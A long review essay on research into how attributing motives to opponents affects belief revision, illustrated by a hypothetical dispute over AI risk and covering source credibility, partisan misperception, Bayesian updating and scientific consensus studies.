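Gierth and Bromme (2019), in *Attacking science on social media*, showed people Facebook posts containing scientific claims about homeopathy, genetically modified organisms, refugee crime or childhood vaccinations. Comments under the posts attacked the researchers' motives, expertise or methods, or pointed to the complexity of the topic. People's existing attitudes determined how they judged the comments, the claims and the sources. On contested topics like these, an accusation may mostly convince people who already reject the claim.

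The size of the effect also varies between kinds of research. In a meta-analysis cited in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, Kumkale and colleagues found that the credibility of sources had an average effect on attitudes of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. This is close to the effect of the consulting fee on students. Barnes, Neumann and Draznin-Nagy (2020), in *Source Related Argumentation Found in Science Websites*, cite research on negative attacks in politics that found an effect of only 0.04. Voters usually know something about the candidates and have often chosen a side, which may explain some of the difference, though the attacks in that research were not all about motives.

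In *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) ran two experiments and found that high credibility could make a speaker more persuasive, less persuasive or neither, depending on the circumstances. Their results suggest that the listener's initial opinion matters, so it is risky to apply a number from the foot powder experiments to people who have been arguing for years.

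Time may also weaken the effect of suspicion. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people identical messages from trustworthy and untrustworthy sources. At first people discounted what came from the untrustworthy ones, but later they tended to separate the content from the source. Ruth might dismiss Colin's argument because of his shares, then think about it a month later without remembering where she read it. The meta-analysis by Kumkale and colleagues likewise found that the effect of credibility depends on how long researchers wait before measuring attitudes. Barnes and colleagues collected their ratings immediately after the criticism, so their results can't show whether the suspicion would have lasted. In a continuing dispute, though, opponents can repeat the accusation whenever the argument comes up, which may stop people from forgetting the source.

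### Scientists who want to persuade

A motive can reduce trust even if it is not a bad one. Rabinovich, Morton and Birney (2012), in *Communicating climate science*, told some people that climate scientists aim to inform the public and told others that the scientists aim to persuade the public to act. Scientists can want people to act on a danger and still be completely honest, like a doctor who urges a patient to stop smoking.

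*Perceived Motives of Scientists Affect Believability of Climate Science*, a summary from the North American Association for Environmental Education, describes the two studies. In the first, 57 people each read one of the two descriptions and saw no climate data. Those told that scientists aim to persuade had less trust in scientists and were less willing to take part in environmental activities.

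In the second study, 114 people read one of the same descriptions and then a short text that supposedly came from climate scientists. Half received a list of facts about climate change. The others received the same facts, each preceded by a false statement that it refuted, which made the text more openly persuasive. People responded better to the plain list if they expected scientists to inform, and to the persuasive version if they expected persuasion.

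The second result is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that people resist when they suspect an agenda. If they did, those who expected persuasion should have resisted the persuasive text most. Perhaps they thought the plain list hid an agenda and gave the persuasive text credit for being open about its purpose. If so, Ruth's institute might lose more trust by claiming to have no agenda than by admitting to one.

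The first study has the same limitation as the comparison between the two mayoral candidates. Because it used only two descriptions, it is unclear whether describing scientists as persuading lowered trust or describing them as informing raised it. *Controversy matters* describes another experiment in which people thought a climate scientist intended to persuade them even when the scientist only reported recent findings. If people normally assume that scientists intend to persuade, the description of them as neutral informants may have caused most of the difference in trust.

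Also, neither study measured belief revision directly. Rabinovich and colleagues measured trust and willingness to act, and added environmental concern in the second study. They found that trust statistically accounted for the link between perceived motives and willingness to act. But someone could become less willing to act because she resents pressure, without changing her estimate of how fast the planet is warming.

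### Peace plans from the other side

*Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) studied reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews evaluated a real peace plan that Israelis had written. They rated it less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government.

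In the second study, both Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs devalued a Palestinian plan when they thought it came from the other side. Arabs and Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, also saw a proposal from Israel's dovish government as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. The hawks' reaction shows that people can treat a source from their own nation as an opponent.

These experiments changed the name on the plan without telling participants anything about motives. Participants may have supplied a motive themselves, reasoning that an enemy would offer only what suits its own interests. *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction* describes an experiment in which Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession that their own side had proposed. Their ratings of the concession depended on whether the report said the other side had accepted or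 rejected it. That result fits the idea that people treat an opponent's approval as a sign that a deal is bad for their own side.

This can be a reasonable inference, since someone's eagerness to sign a contract is some evidence of what it contains. The same terms can also mean different things depending on who wrote them. In a hypothetical proposal, "security arrangements" might suggest border checkpoints if one side wrote it and international observers if the other did. The third study by Maoz and colleagues examined such differences in how people read a proposal's terms.

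Rating a peace plan also differs from judging whether a factual claim is true. The closest parallel in the AI dispute would be a draft law on reporting accidents. Ruth might like the draft less if she learned that Colin's company wrote it, but she could suspect a loophole without changing her estimate of the risk from AI. Reactive devaluation is therefore better evidence about willingness to negotiate than about willingness to revise beliefs.

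### Comparing malice, self-interest, ideology and incompetence

The foot powder experiments compare different charges most directly, and in them charges of incompetence did far less damage than charges of self-interest or fraud. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may care less about a scientist's ability than about his benevolence and integrity. If so, Colin would hurt Ruth's credibility more by mentioning her donors than by saying that she has never trained a large model.

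The wording of the charges makes this conclusion less secure. The sentences about fraud described findings by an ethics committee of the National Science Foundation, and the sentence about consulting described a specific financial tie. The charges of incompetence were vaguer, based on a university's reputation and the opinion of unnamed colleagues. A finding by the same committee that Dr. Martinez had repeatedly botched his calculations might have lowered belief as much as the consulting fee did. Failing to use a control group is also a kind of incompetence, and learning of it lowered belief substantially, perhaps because the mistake directly affected the claim.

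Scientists may also rank these charges differently. Barnes and colleagues cite a study by Wolters and others in which scientists rated the quality of a researcher's methods as much more important to credibility than the source of funding. But a scientist may sincerely rate methods above money and still react to a consulting fee.

Fraud is an attempt to deceive, so it is the closest these experiments come to giving a source a malicious motive. Past fraud reduced belief somewhat more than a conflict of interest did in both samples, but the difference was not significant. Because the researchers made many comparisons, they used a strict threshold for significance and could have missed a small additional effect of dishonesty. None of the scientists in the questionnaire wanted to harm anyone, so the results do not show whether wanting to do harm would lower belief further.

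The mayoral candidate with an environmental past lost persuasiveness, and so did the chatbot that people thought was politically biased. But neither experiment compared ideology with a financial motive using the same claim, so it is hard to tell which reduces persuasiveness more. An ideological label can also be hard to separate from the message, because people may infer a speaker's politics from what he warns about. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* (Vraga, Myers and colleagues, 2018) reports a nationally representative experiment with Americans in which talking about the risks of a controversial issue sometimes changed how people saw a scientist's political orientation and credibility. Liberals adjusted their view of the scientist's politics more when the topic was the risks of marijuana than when it was other issues.

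None of these researchers compared all four explanations by telling separate groups that the same claim came from a malicious, self-interested, ideological or incompetent source. The method in Birnbaum and Stegner's *Source Credibility in Social Judgment* (1979) could be adapted to do this. In five experiments, people judged the value of hypothetical used cars, using estimates from sources who had examined them. The sources differed in mechanical expertise and, separately, in whether they were friends of the buyer, friends of the seller or neutral. A new version could add a source with a grudge against the buyer and one devoted to a particular make of car. The change in people's price estimates would show the effect of each label in dollars.

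### The person accused

An accusation may also make its target less willing to revise their beliefs. If Colin is honest and Ruth calls him a liar, he knows she is wrong, and that is evidence about her judgment. Suppose he thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she is a careful judge of people. He also thinks a careful judge would call an honest man a liar one time in ten, and a careless judge would do so half the time. After her accusation, he should lower his estimate that she is careful from 80 percent to about 44 percent. If he believes that people who are careless about motives tend to be careless about evidence, he will give less weight to her next argument about AI.

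Someone accused of being biased by donors or shares will find the charge harder to check, and because of the bias blind spot, Colin would probably reject it even if it were true. Kennedy and Pronin's conflict spiral is another reason to expect resistance.

People dislike labels of this kind. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* reports that online commenters, whether or not they favoured conspiracy explanations, generally refused to call their own beliefs "conspiracy theories". They often argued when others did so, and many called the term a slur used to marginalize dissent. *Call it a conspiracy* likewise says that believers reject both "conspiracy theory" and "conspiracy theorist".

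*The Dual Impact of Believing and Spreading Conspiracy Theories* cites research in which people judged a hypothetical politician who promoted conspiracy theories to be less trustworthy, benevolent and competent than one who opposed them. Someone who wants to avoid that judgement might stop defending a belief in public but still hold it, so silence after an accusation is not evidence that they have changed their mind.

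Rejecting a label doesn't necessarily mean holding the belief more firmly, either. *Online communication as a window to conspiracist worldviews* also cites experiments in which calling a claim a conspiracy theory did not reduce belief in it. This suggests the label is a poor way to persuade people. It doesn't show whether a personal accusation makes them more stubborn, because the experiments labeled a claim, whereas Ruth is accusing Colin himself.

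Testing the effect on Colin would require two groups of people in his position. Both would read the same argument from Ruth, but only one would also read that people like them lie about the danger. Each person would give a private estimate of the risk before and after reading. If the accused group changed their estimates less, Ruth's accusation would have made her argument less persuasive to the people she was trying to convince, whatever it did for her reputation among bystanders.

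## Experiments that correct beliefs about opponents' motives

If Ruth's suspicion of Colin keeps her from revising her estimate, showing her that the suspicion is false should make her easier to persuade. Several research teams have corrected people's mistaken beliefs about their opponents. These corrections usually improve people's opinion of the other side, but it is much less clear that they change people's views on the disputed issue.

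### Correcting a charge of obstruction

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, came close to correcting a malicious attribution. Democrats and Republicans read that their own party was pushing through a change that could hurt the other party, such as making a sitting governor from that party disclose their taxes. They estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike the change, oppose it and find it unacceptable. Other participants read that the opposing party was pushing through such a change against their own party, and gave their own reactions. Both parties greatly overestimated how badly the other would react.

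People made the same mistake when the story mentioned only "Party A" and "Party B", so the mistake doesn't seem to depend on their beliefs about actual Democrats or Republicans. When a party did something that helped its rival, people's predictions of the rival's reaction were about right.

People who expected more dislike were also more likely to agree that their opponents were purposefully obstructing the process. In the last experiment, 1,122 people estimated the other party's reaction, and some then saw how its members had actually reacted. This group rated their belief in deliberate obstruction about 4 points lower, on a scale from 1 to 100, than people who were only reminded of their own estimates (95 percent confidence interval, 0.5 to 7.7). The correction lowered the rating by a further 2.7 points for every ten points by which someone had overestimated the other side's reaction.

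A week later, Lees and Cikara found no sign of the effect, though they think too few people answered the follow-up to rule out a lasting effect. Ruggeri and colleagues (2021), including Lees and Cikara, repeated two of the experiments in *The general fault in our fault lines* with 10,207 people in 26 countries, using group divisions that mattered locally. People in most places again overestimated their opponents' negativity, and they again imputed bad motives less after being told so.

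Nobody in the original experiment had to say whether the governor should disclose their taxes. Someone could stop believing that the other party is obstructing out of spite and still think that party is completely wrong about the law.

### Opponents' character

Other researchers have corrected beliefs about opponents' general character. In *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (2024), Puryear, Kubin and colleagues asked Americans what share of each party approved of acts such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, people guessed that 23 percent of their opponents approved. The true figure was below 5 percent in both parties, according to the researchers' account in the Scientific American article *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*.

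Participants also guessed 13 percent for their own side, so not all of the error reflects a low opinion of opponents. Offering half of them 50 cents for accurate answers lowered their guesses about opponents by only 3 points, which was not quite significant (p = .06). By contrast, the $12 prize in Waytz and colleagues' experiment had reversed people's answers.

A little information was enough to correct the mistake. In one experiment, 202 people on and around a university campus read about Jeff, who strongly held the opposite political views. Half also read that Jeff considered six obvious wrongs immoral. They were less inclined to describe him in dehumanizing terms, such as saying he lacked self-restraint, like an animal, and more willing to engage with the other side. In a pilot study, 80 percent of people had predicted that such information would not change how they judged someone.

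After receiving similar information, fewer people opted out of working with an opponent. The information worked better than learning that the opponent shared their hobbies, and it also improved their opinion of the opposing party as a whole. According to PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents*, nobody knows how long these effects last.

Ruth could learn that Colin disapproves of embezzlement and still think his shares affect his judgement of AI. This correction would mainly weaken her charge that he knowingly lies about the danger, because a man with ordinary morals is less likely to do that.

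A related correction had longer-lasting effects. *Many Americans Don't See Their Political Rivals as People* (Simmons, 2022) describes research by Alex Landry, Robb Willer and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans rated each other on a scale from 0 (ape) to 100 (fully human). Each side placed the other 20 to 30 points below fully human, but thought the other would place them 60 points below. In three experiments, a 45-second text with the true figures made people dehumanize their opponents less, and the researchers could still detect the effect a week later.

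Landry's team also found that people who read the correction agreed somewhat less with anti-democratic statements, such as that their party should do everything it can to hurt the other party, even if this hurts the country in the short term. Landry called the change "not a huge improvement". It appeared only among Democrats, although the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

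A similar correction, delivered in a three-minute video, did best in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a large study of ways to reduce anti-democratic attitudes. The organizers compared 25 proposals chosen from more than 250 submissions. Landry thinks such messages work better when they show real political rivals rejecting the idea that their opponents are less than human.

These results suggest that correcting a belief about opponents can affect more than feelings toward them. Broockman and colleagues, by contrast, found few political effects when they reduced dislike alone. But support for hurting the other party, unlike an estimate of the risk from AI, depends directly on what people think of that party's members.

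### Opponents who want to learn

Colin's remark that Ruth's circle drops anyone who doubts its answer implies that she has no interest in learning why he disagrees. Collins, Dorison and colleagues (2022), in *Underestimating Counterparts' Learning Goals Impairs Conflictual Conversations*, studied this belief in seven experiments with 2,614 adults. Participants consistently thought they were more willing to learn about opposing views than the people who disagreed with them were. The less willing they thought an opponent was, the more negatively they judged that person and the worse they expected a conversation to go.

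Collins and colleagues then gave some participants brief information that made opponents seem more willing to learn, in both American party politics and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In both settings, these participants disparaged their opponents less, became more willing to engage with them in future, and rated their arguments more favourably.

After Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, was accused of falsifying data in other research, her three co-authors checked this work. They stated in Many Co-Authors' *Living #2* (2023) that Gino had not helped collect data for any of the studies and that they could reproduce every published result from the raw data.

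The higher ratings of opponents' arguments are the result most relevant to belief revision. But as with Kunda's coffee drinkers, people's ratings of an argument may not show whether it changes their minds. Someone who has just learned that an opponent wants to listen might praise the opponent's argument out of courtesy without changing their mind.

*Respect and political disagreement* similarly concludes that people should devalue the other group's arguments less when that group treats them with respect as equals. This judgement is also about the quality of what opponents say.

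In *Exposure to opposing reasons reduces negative impressions of ideological opponents*, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues (2020) found that people thought better of their opponents after reading arguments for the other side. They also found that people assume their opponents are less likely than their allies to have good reasons. Those who assumed this most strongly were the most likely to say that opponents lacked intellectual ability and moral character.

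This counts somewhat against the claim that thinking badly of opponents stops people from taking in their arguments. These participants took in enough of the opposing case to see that a decent person might believe it. Ruth could do the same with Colin's argument, conclude that he is honest but mistaken, and keep her estimate at 20 percent.

A mistake about what opponents know may explain Ruth's harshest charge. *Political polarization* describes research on the "curse of knowledge", the error of assuming that other people know what you know. Someone who makes this error will think an opponent knows the right answer and opposes it anyway, and will easily mistake this for malice. Prompting people to think about how differences in knowledge lead to different opinions reduced the error's effects. If Ruth remembers that Colin has never seen her institute's test results, she no longer needs to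 assume he is lying.

### How stubborn people expect others to be

Collins and colleagues asked people how willing their opponents were to learn, but did not compare the answers with how much anyone revised a belief. In *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, Agranov and Detkova (2026) compared people's revisions with the revisions others expected them to make, but did not try to correct any belief about motives.

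Their 603 American participants rated the chance that various factual statements were true, received a "true" or "false" signal, and rated the statements again. Everyone knew whether the signal was right 65 or 90 percent of the time. Some participants then saw another person's starting belief and signal, and predicted that person's updated belief. Three of the twelve statements were political, such as one about how much the United States spends on foreign aid.

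Agranov and Detkova fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give too little weight to their starting belief, to the signal, or to both:

log odds after = c × log odds before + d × log likelihood ratio

A perfect Bayesian has c = 1 and d = 1. The table applies their estimates to someone who starts at 20 percent and gets a "true" signal that is right 90 percent of the time.

| | c | d | Belief after the signal |
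|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Neutral statements: own revision | 0.56 | 0.48 | 57% |
| Neutral statements: revision expected of others | 0.29 | 0.49 | 66% |
| Political statements: own revision | 0.52 | 0.39 | 53% |
| Political statements: revision expected of others | 0.74 | 0.30 | 41% |

People expected others to hold on to their starting beliefs less than they themselves did on neutral statements, but more on political ones, where they also expected others to give less weight to the evidence. So people seem to have exaggerated others' stubbornness only on political statements. This comparison relies on three statements, and participants predicting other people's revisions saw only one starting belief for each. They also didn't know which party the other person belonged to, and might have expected even more stubbornness from a declared opponent.

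When people who claimed to be completely certain received a signal that contradicted them, their confidence fell to 63 percent on average. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change the belief of someone who gives a claim a probability of 100 percent. Others predicted that these people would become less confident.

In another part of the experiment, participants predicted how a group would revise its beliefs on average, without seeing which signals the group received. When they disagreed with the group, they expected the signals to bring it closer to their own view, by about 12 points if the signals were right 65 percent of the time and 17 points if right 90 percent of the time. For political statements, they expected a shift of about 10 points for either kind of signal.

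An ideal Bayesian who thinks a claim is probably true would also expect most evidence to favour it, and so to move doubters closer to her view. Ruth was therefore reasonable to be confident that Colin would change his mind when she sent him the papers. But she was wrong to treat his failure to do so as a sign of bad faith, because people in this experiment updated much less than Bayes' rule requires even when the signal came from a source without motives.

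People can also misread an opponent's reaction during an argument. In four studies with 1,707 people, reported in *You can't handle the truth!*, Dorison and Minson found that participants overestimated how threatened their opponents felt. This made participants more confident that they could persuade those opponents. If Colin looks uncomfortable, Ruth may think her argument is persuading him, and be even more suspicious when he still says 5 percent.

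### Taking the other side's perspective

Asking people to imagine an opponent's point of view, instead of telling them facts about their opponents, can backfire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open* describes experiments by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker (2019) in which people came up with arguments for a position they opposed. Those who did so while taking the perspective of someone on the other side became less open to the position than those who only listed arguments.

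The researchers think this happens because people who imagine an opponent come up with arguments that appeal to the opponent's values. If Ruth is asked to think as Colin does, she might write that regulation slows down business, which she doesn't care much about. If she is asked only for reasons why the risk might be small, she might think of some that she finds convincing. In a second experiment, taking the perspective of someone who shared their values made people more open.

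These experiments come closer to the disputed question than most of the others because they measure openness to a position rather than attitudes toward its supporters. They also show that a more charitable exercise doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade. Ruth could understand why a decent man in Colin's position would think the risk is small and still find his reasons unconvincing.

Believing that empathy is useful seems to have better effects. According to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Santos and colleagues reduced partisans' animosity by leading them to believe that empathy for the other party would make them more persuasive. Santos and colleagues (2022) also found that this belief helped partisans persuade their opponents. But becoming more persuasive does not necessarily make people more willing to revise their own beliefs.

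Conversation can correct several of these mistakes at once, though part of its effect may come from people discovering that they agree. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports that the discussions worked less well when participants disagreed. Ruth and Colin do disagree, so they can't count on discovering agreement. They might still learn a lot about each other's motives if they worked together for months, as opponents have done in an adversarial collaboration on AI risk.

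### Effects on opponents and on the issue

The table shows what each study changed and what it found. "None" in the last column means the main findings are about opponents rather than the disputed issue. A dash in the second-to-last column means there is no known follow-up.

| Study | What researchers corrected or changed | Outcome and effect | How long it lasted | Finding on belief about the disputed matter |
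|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lees and Cikara | Belief about how badly opponents react to one's own side | Belief in deliberate obstruction fell by about 4 points out of 100 | No effect found after a week | None |
| Ruggeri and colleagues | The same belief, in 26 countries | People imputed bad motives less | – | None |
| Puryear and colleagues | Belief that opponents accept obvious wrongs | Less dehumanization, more willingness to engage | Unknown | None |
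| Landry and colleagues | Belief about how much opponents dehumanize one's own side | Less dehumanization, slightly less support for anti-democratic actions | At least a week | None |
| Strengthening Democracy Challenge | 25 different approaches | A video correcting beliefs about dehumanization did best | – | None |
| Collins and colleagues | Belief that opponents don't want to learn | Less derogation, more willingness to engage | – | None, but people rated opponents' arguments more favourably |
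| Stanley and colleagues | Exposure to opponents' arguments | Better impressions of opponents | – | None |
| Catapano and colleagues | Taking an opponent's perspective | Less openness, or more if the opponent shared one's values | – | Openness to the opposing position |
| Santos and colleagues | Belief that empathy makes people persuasive | Less animosity | – | Helped with persuading others |
| Agranov and Detkova | Nothing | People expected others to be more stubborn about politics than they were | – | Yes, before and after evidence |

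The only researchers in the table who measured beliefs about factual claims before and after presenting evidence did not try to change anyone's opinion of an opponent. Most of the researchers who did change such opinions measured only how people viewed the opponent.

Adding a belief question to the existing experiments would not be enough. Suppose a correction lowers Ruth's suspicion that Colin is a hired advocate from 50 percent to 46, roughly the size of the change in Lees and Cikara's ratings. His argument would then lower her belief from 20 percent to 15.3, compared with 15.8 in the earlier calculation. Researchers would need tens of thousands of participants to detect that half-point difference, so motives could still matter even if a smaller experiment found no effect. Removing her suspicion completely would lower her belief to about 8 percent, a difference that would be much easier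 to detect.

Participants would also need evidence to update on. If Ruth learns that Colin is honest but hears no argument from him, she has no new evidence about AI, except for any argument she already dismissed because of his supposed motives. She ought to give that argument the weight she denied it, but she may have forgotten it, or may remember only that it was no good. An experiment could test this by correcting one group's belief about Colin's motives before they hear his argument and another group's afterwards. If only the first group revised its estimate properly, then the correction would make Ruth fairer to Colin's future arguments without undoing the effect of her earlier suspicion.

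## Disputes over climate, vaccines and scientific findings

Most of the experiments on opponents' motives used party politics, where people often choose a side for its values and know little about the details. Ruth and Colin disagree about a risk, and both know the field. Their dispute resembles those over climate change and vaccines, which also concern risks, and those among scientists, who also know their field.

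### Who counts as an expert

Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman tested whom Americans accept as an expert on a contested risk. They placed participants on two scales, one from hierarchy to egalitarianism and one from individualism to communitarianism, and described a scientist with elite credentials. When the scientist thought the evidence on climate change was unsettled, egalitarians were over 50 percentage points less likely than individualists to see him as an expert. The pattern reversed when he called climate change an established risk. The researchers found similar results for nuclear waste and for laws on carrying concealed guns.

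People who judge expertise this way will also disagree about what most experts think. The Journalist's Resource reports that 78 percent of egalitarian communitarians thought most expert scientists agreed that global warming was occurring. Among hierarchical individualists, 81 percent thought scientists were divided or that most disagreed.

Participants in this experiment didn't have to impute a motive to anyone. Ruth could likewise think Colin is honest but dismiss him because she decides he isn't a real expert, so persuading her of his honesty might not make her listen. Her doubt could be partly reasonable, since someone who is nearly sure of a claim has grounds to question the competence of a person who denies it. But credentials are evidence too, and the 50-point gap suggests that many participants gave them little weight.

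Kahan later argued on the Cultural Cognition Project's website that liberals and conservatives both already know that climate scientists think humans are causing climate change and expect it to do serious harm. He therefore doubted that telling people about the consensus would end the controversy. If he is right, some people know what the experts think and discount it.

### What agreement suggests about scientists

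When nearly all the scientists in a field agree, they may have found the truth or they may share a bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, examined which explanation people infer. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans were causing climate change. At each level, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the claim was to be true. They also rated the scientists' bias (how likely a scientist was to give an opinion regardless of the evidence) and skill (how likely an unbiased scientist was to discern the truth).

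Among the 847 people who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement among scientists raised belief in human-caused climate change by an average of 0.24 points, so going from 50 to 99 percent raised it by about 12 points. On average, people's ratings of the scientists in the majority also rose, by about 7 points for skill and 5 for bias.

This combination can be rational. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a claim is true and a 50 percent chance that the field is biased in favour of it. She thinks a biased field would reach 97 percent agreement nine times in ten, whether or not the claim is true. An honest field would do so six times in ten if the claim is true and one time in fifty if it is false. When she hears that 97 percent agree, her confidence in the claim should rise to 62 percent and her suspicion of bias to 74 percent. If her initial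 suspicion had been only 10 percent, her confidence in the claim should have risen to 85 percent.

For 26 percent of participants, more agreement lowered belief on average. When agreement rose from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of participants lowered their rating, though people may move a few points either way on a 100-point scale without meaning much by it.

Changes in how participants saw the scientists explained 12 percent of the variation in these revisions, while demographics and general trust in university scientists explained 7 percent. Coppock found that different groups respond to information in parallel. Orchinik and colleagues suggest that this largely holds for demographic groups but may not hold for people who make different inferences about the source.

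But perceived skill mattered more than perceived bias. In a statistical model, changes in participants' opinions of the scientists accounted for 45 percent of the effect of agreement on belief, and more than half of that share came from perceived skill. In two further samples, the figures were 40 and 9 percent, again mostly from perceived skill. Participants rated the scientists and the claim together, so some may have judged the scientists skilled because they had come to believe the claim.

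Reassuring participants about bias did little. The researchers had 861 other participants read about the institutions that limit bias in climate science, and 837 read about the field's long history. Neither text changed perceived bias much, but the history text raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points and made scientists in the majority seem more skilled. If Ruth's institute wants Colin to believe its reports, it may do better to show him how it runs its tests than to tell him that its donors have no say in them.

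Evidence is mixed on whether distrustful people resist messages about the scientific consensus on climate change. In a test on 10,527 people in 27 countries, a consensus message worked better on people with lower trust in climate scientists. These people had also underestimated the consensus more, so they had more to learn. The effect on belief in climate change was small, at no more than about a tenth of a standard deviation. Orchinik and colleagues cite a study in 63 countries in which consensus messages worked on liberals but not on other groups.

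### How people explain scientific disputes

A member of the public who hears Ruth and Colin disagree must also decide why two informed people reached different answers. In *Why do scientists disagree?*, Dieckmann and Johnson (2019) gave 605 Americans a short description of a real dispute about dark matter, marijuana or future sea levels. Participants then rated 30 possible causes of scientific disagreement from 1 (never a cause) to 5 (almost always a cause).

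The researchers wrote items about five kinds of cause, but the answers fell into three groups. People who blamed money and promotion also tended to blame scientists' values and political beliefs, so self-interest and ideology formed one group. Competence and research methods formed the second, and the difficulty of the question formed the third. Ordinary listeners may therefore not distinguish Colin's charge that Ruth's institute depends on donors from his charge that her circle settled on its answer years ago.

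| Average rating (1–5) | Sea levels | Marijuana | Dark matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and methods | 3.51 | 3.46 | 3.43 |
| Interests and values | 3.34 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| Complexity and uncertainty | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.45 |

People rated interests and values as a less likely cause of the dispute over dark matter, where it is hard to see who would profit from either answer, than of the other disputes. Their ratings therefore depended partly on the dispute, but they also tended to endorse all the explanations together. In a second study of 373 people, those who saw science as less credible rated every kind of cause as more likely in a dispute over nanotechnology, even the complexity of the subject, which is not the scientists' fault. Dieckmann and Johnson think this reflects general mistrust. Someone who ticks "scientists want money" on a questionnaire may be expressing little more than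 distrust of scientists.

Knowing more does not reliably stop people from imputing motives. In the nanotechnology dispute, people who understood scientific reasoning better were more likely to blame interests and values. In an earlier survey, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (*Public perceptions of expert disagreement*) found that people who said they knew more about a topic tended to blame financial or ideological bias. People with little education or knowledge of the topic were more likely to blame incompetence, and the most educated and cognitively able were more likely to blame the subject's complexity.

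None of this shows that people's explanations for a dispute affect what they believe. Dieckmann and Johnson say it is unknown to what extent people dismiss a scientific conclusion because of what they think caused the dispute over it.

### Suspicion of vaccine makers

Vaccine critics often make accusations about money. ConscienHealth's *Is Ad Hominem Logic Creeping into Scholarly Discourse?* credits Barnes with observing that 91 percent of anti-vaccine websites mention conflicts of interest in biomedical research. In his experiments with unfamiliar claims, a consulting fee reduced belief about as much as fraud did, so these critics may have chosen an effective argument.

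The accusation is partly true, because manufacturers profit from selling vaccines. A parent has reason to discount a company's assurance that its own product is safe, as smokers had reason to discount the tobacco committee. That reason does not apply to a university or a health service that earns nothing from sales. To dismiss their findings too, the parent has to believe that the companies have bought these institutions or that the institutions have some other reason to lie. Each of these beliefs leads the parent to distrust a source that could have corrected the first suspicion, as in Nguyen's echo chambers.

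It is harder to establish how much this matters for belief. Baxter-King and colleagues compared how Democrats and Republicans responded to facts about COVID vaccines, but party affiliation does not show which parents think manufacturers hide injuries. A direct test would record that suspicion first, show everyone the same safety data, some from a manufacturer and some from an independent hospital, and measure belief in the vaccine's safety before and after. If suspicious parents changed their beliefs less than other parents only when the data came from the manufacturer, they would be discounting the source. If they also changed less when the data came from the hospital, distrust of the manufacturer could not fully explain the difference.

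### Psychologists and failed replications

Trained experts might revise their beliefs more readily, since they can assess evidence for themselves. McDiarmid (2021), in *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence*, tested this on 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to faculty. They read summaries of experiments that other teams were about to repeat on a large scale. For each, they estimated the size of the effect and the probability that it was more than trivial (a difference between groups of more than 0.1 standard deviations). A year or more later, they read the replication results and made both estimates again.

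McDiarmid compared the new probabilities with a Bayesian benchmark for each person. He treated a psychologist's first answers as a bell curve of possible effect sizes, with mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and the replication as a second curve with mean m₂ and standard error s₂. Combining them gives a new mean:

new mean = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

When a prior belief is combined with new evidence, the more precise of the two counts for more. In McDiarmid's example, a psychologist expects an effect of 0.25 and is 85 percent sure that it exceeds 0.1, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.145. A replication then finds an effect of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05. The new mean is about 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 should fall from 85 percent to 27 percent.

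| Average probability that the effect was more than trivial | Before | After | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists moved about 60 percent of the way to the benchmark when the evidence was unfavourable and about 40 percent when it was favourable. Hill's lay participants moved about 45 percent of the way on the question about household income. The two tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the psychologists' advantage doesn't look large.

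The benchmark assumes that people trust the replication completely, so a psychologist who doubted its methods could reasonably have revised their estimate less. But participants still revised too little when McDiarmid looked only at cases where they had given the replication the top ratings for quality and similarity to the original. After unfavourable results, their average probability was 17 percent, compared with a benchmark of 4 percent.

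McDiarmid looked for signs that the psychologists were protecting their beliefs and found little. They revised their beliefs at least as much as they had predicted before seeing the results. Those who had been confident in an effect did not become clearly more critical of a replication after it went against them. People who were more invested in a finding (who wanted future research to support it) lowered their confidence more after unfavourable evidence, because they had started higher. Among people who started at the same level, each extra point of investment on a five-point scale left them only about 2 percentage points more confident at the end. Expertise on biased reasoning made no difference, while intellectual humility was associated with slightly more revision.

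So experts can revise their beliefs too little even when they have hardly any reason to distrust the source. The replication teams had published their plans in advance, consulted the original researchers and worked in many laboratories. If Ruth revises her beliefs less than Colin thinks she should, he cannot conclude that her donors are responsible, since these psychologists also revised theirs too little and had no donors.

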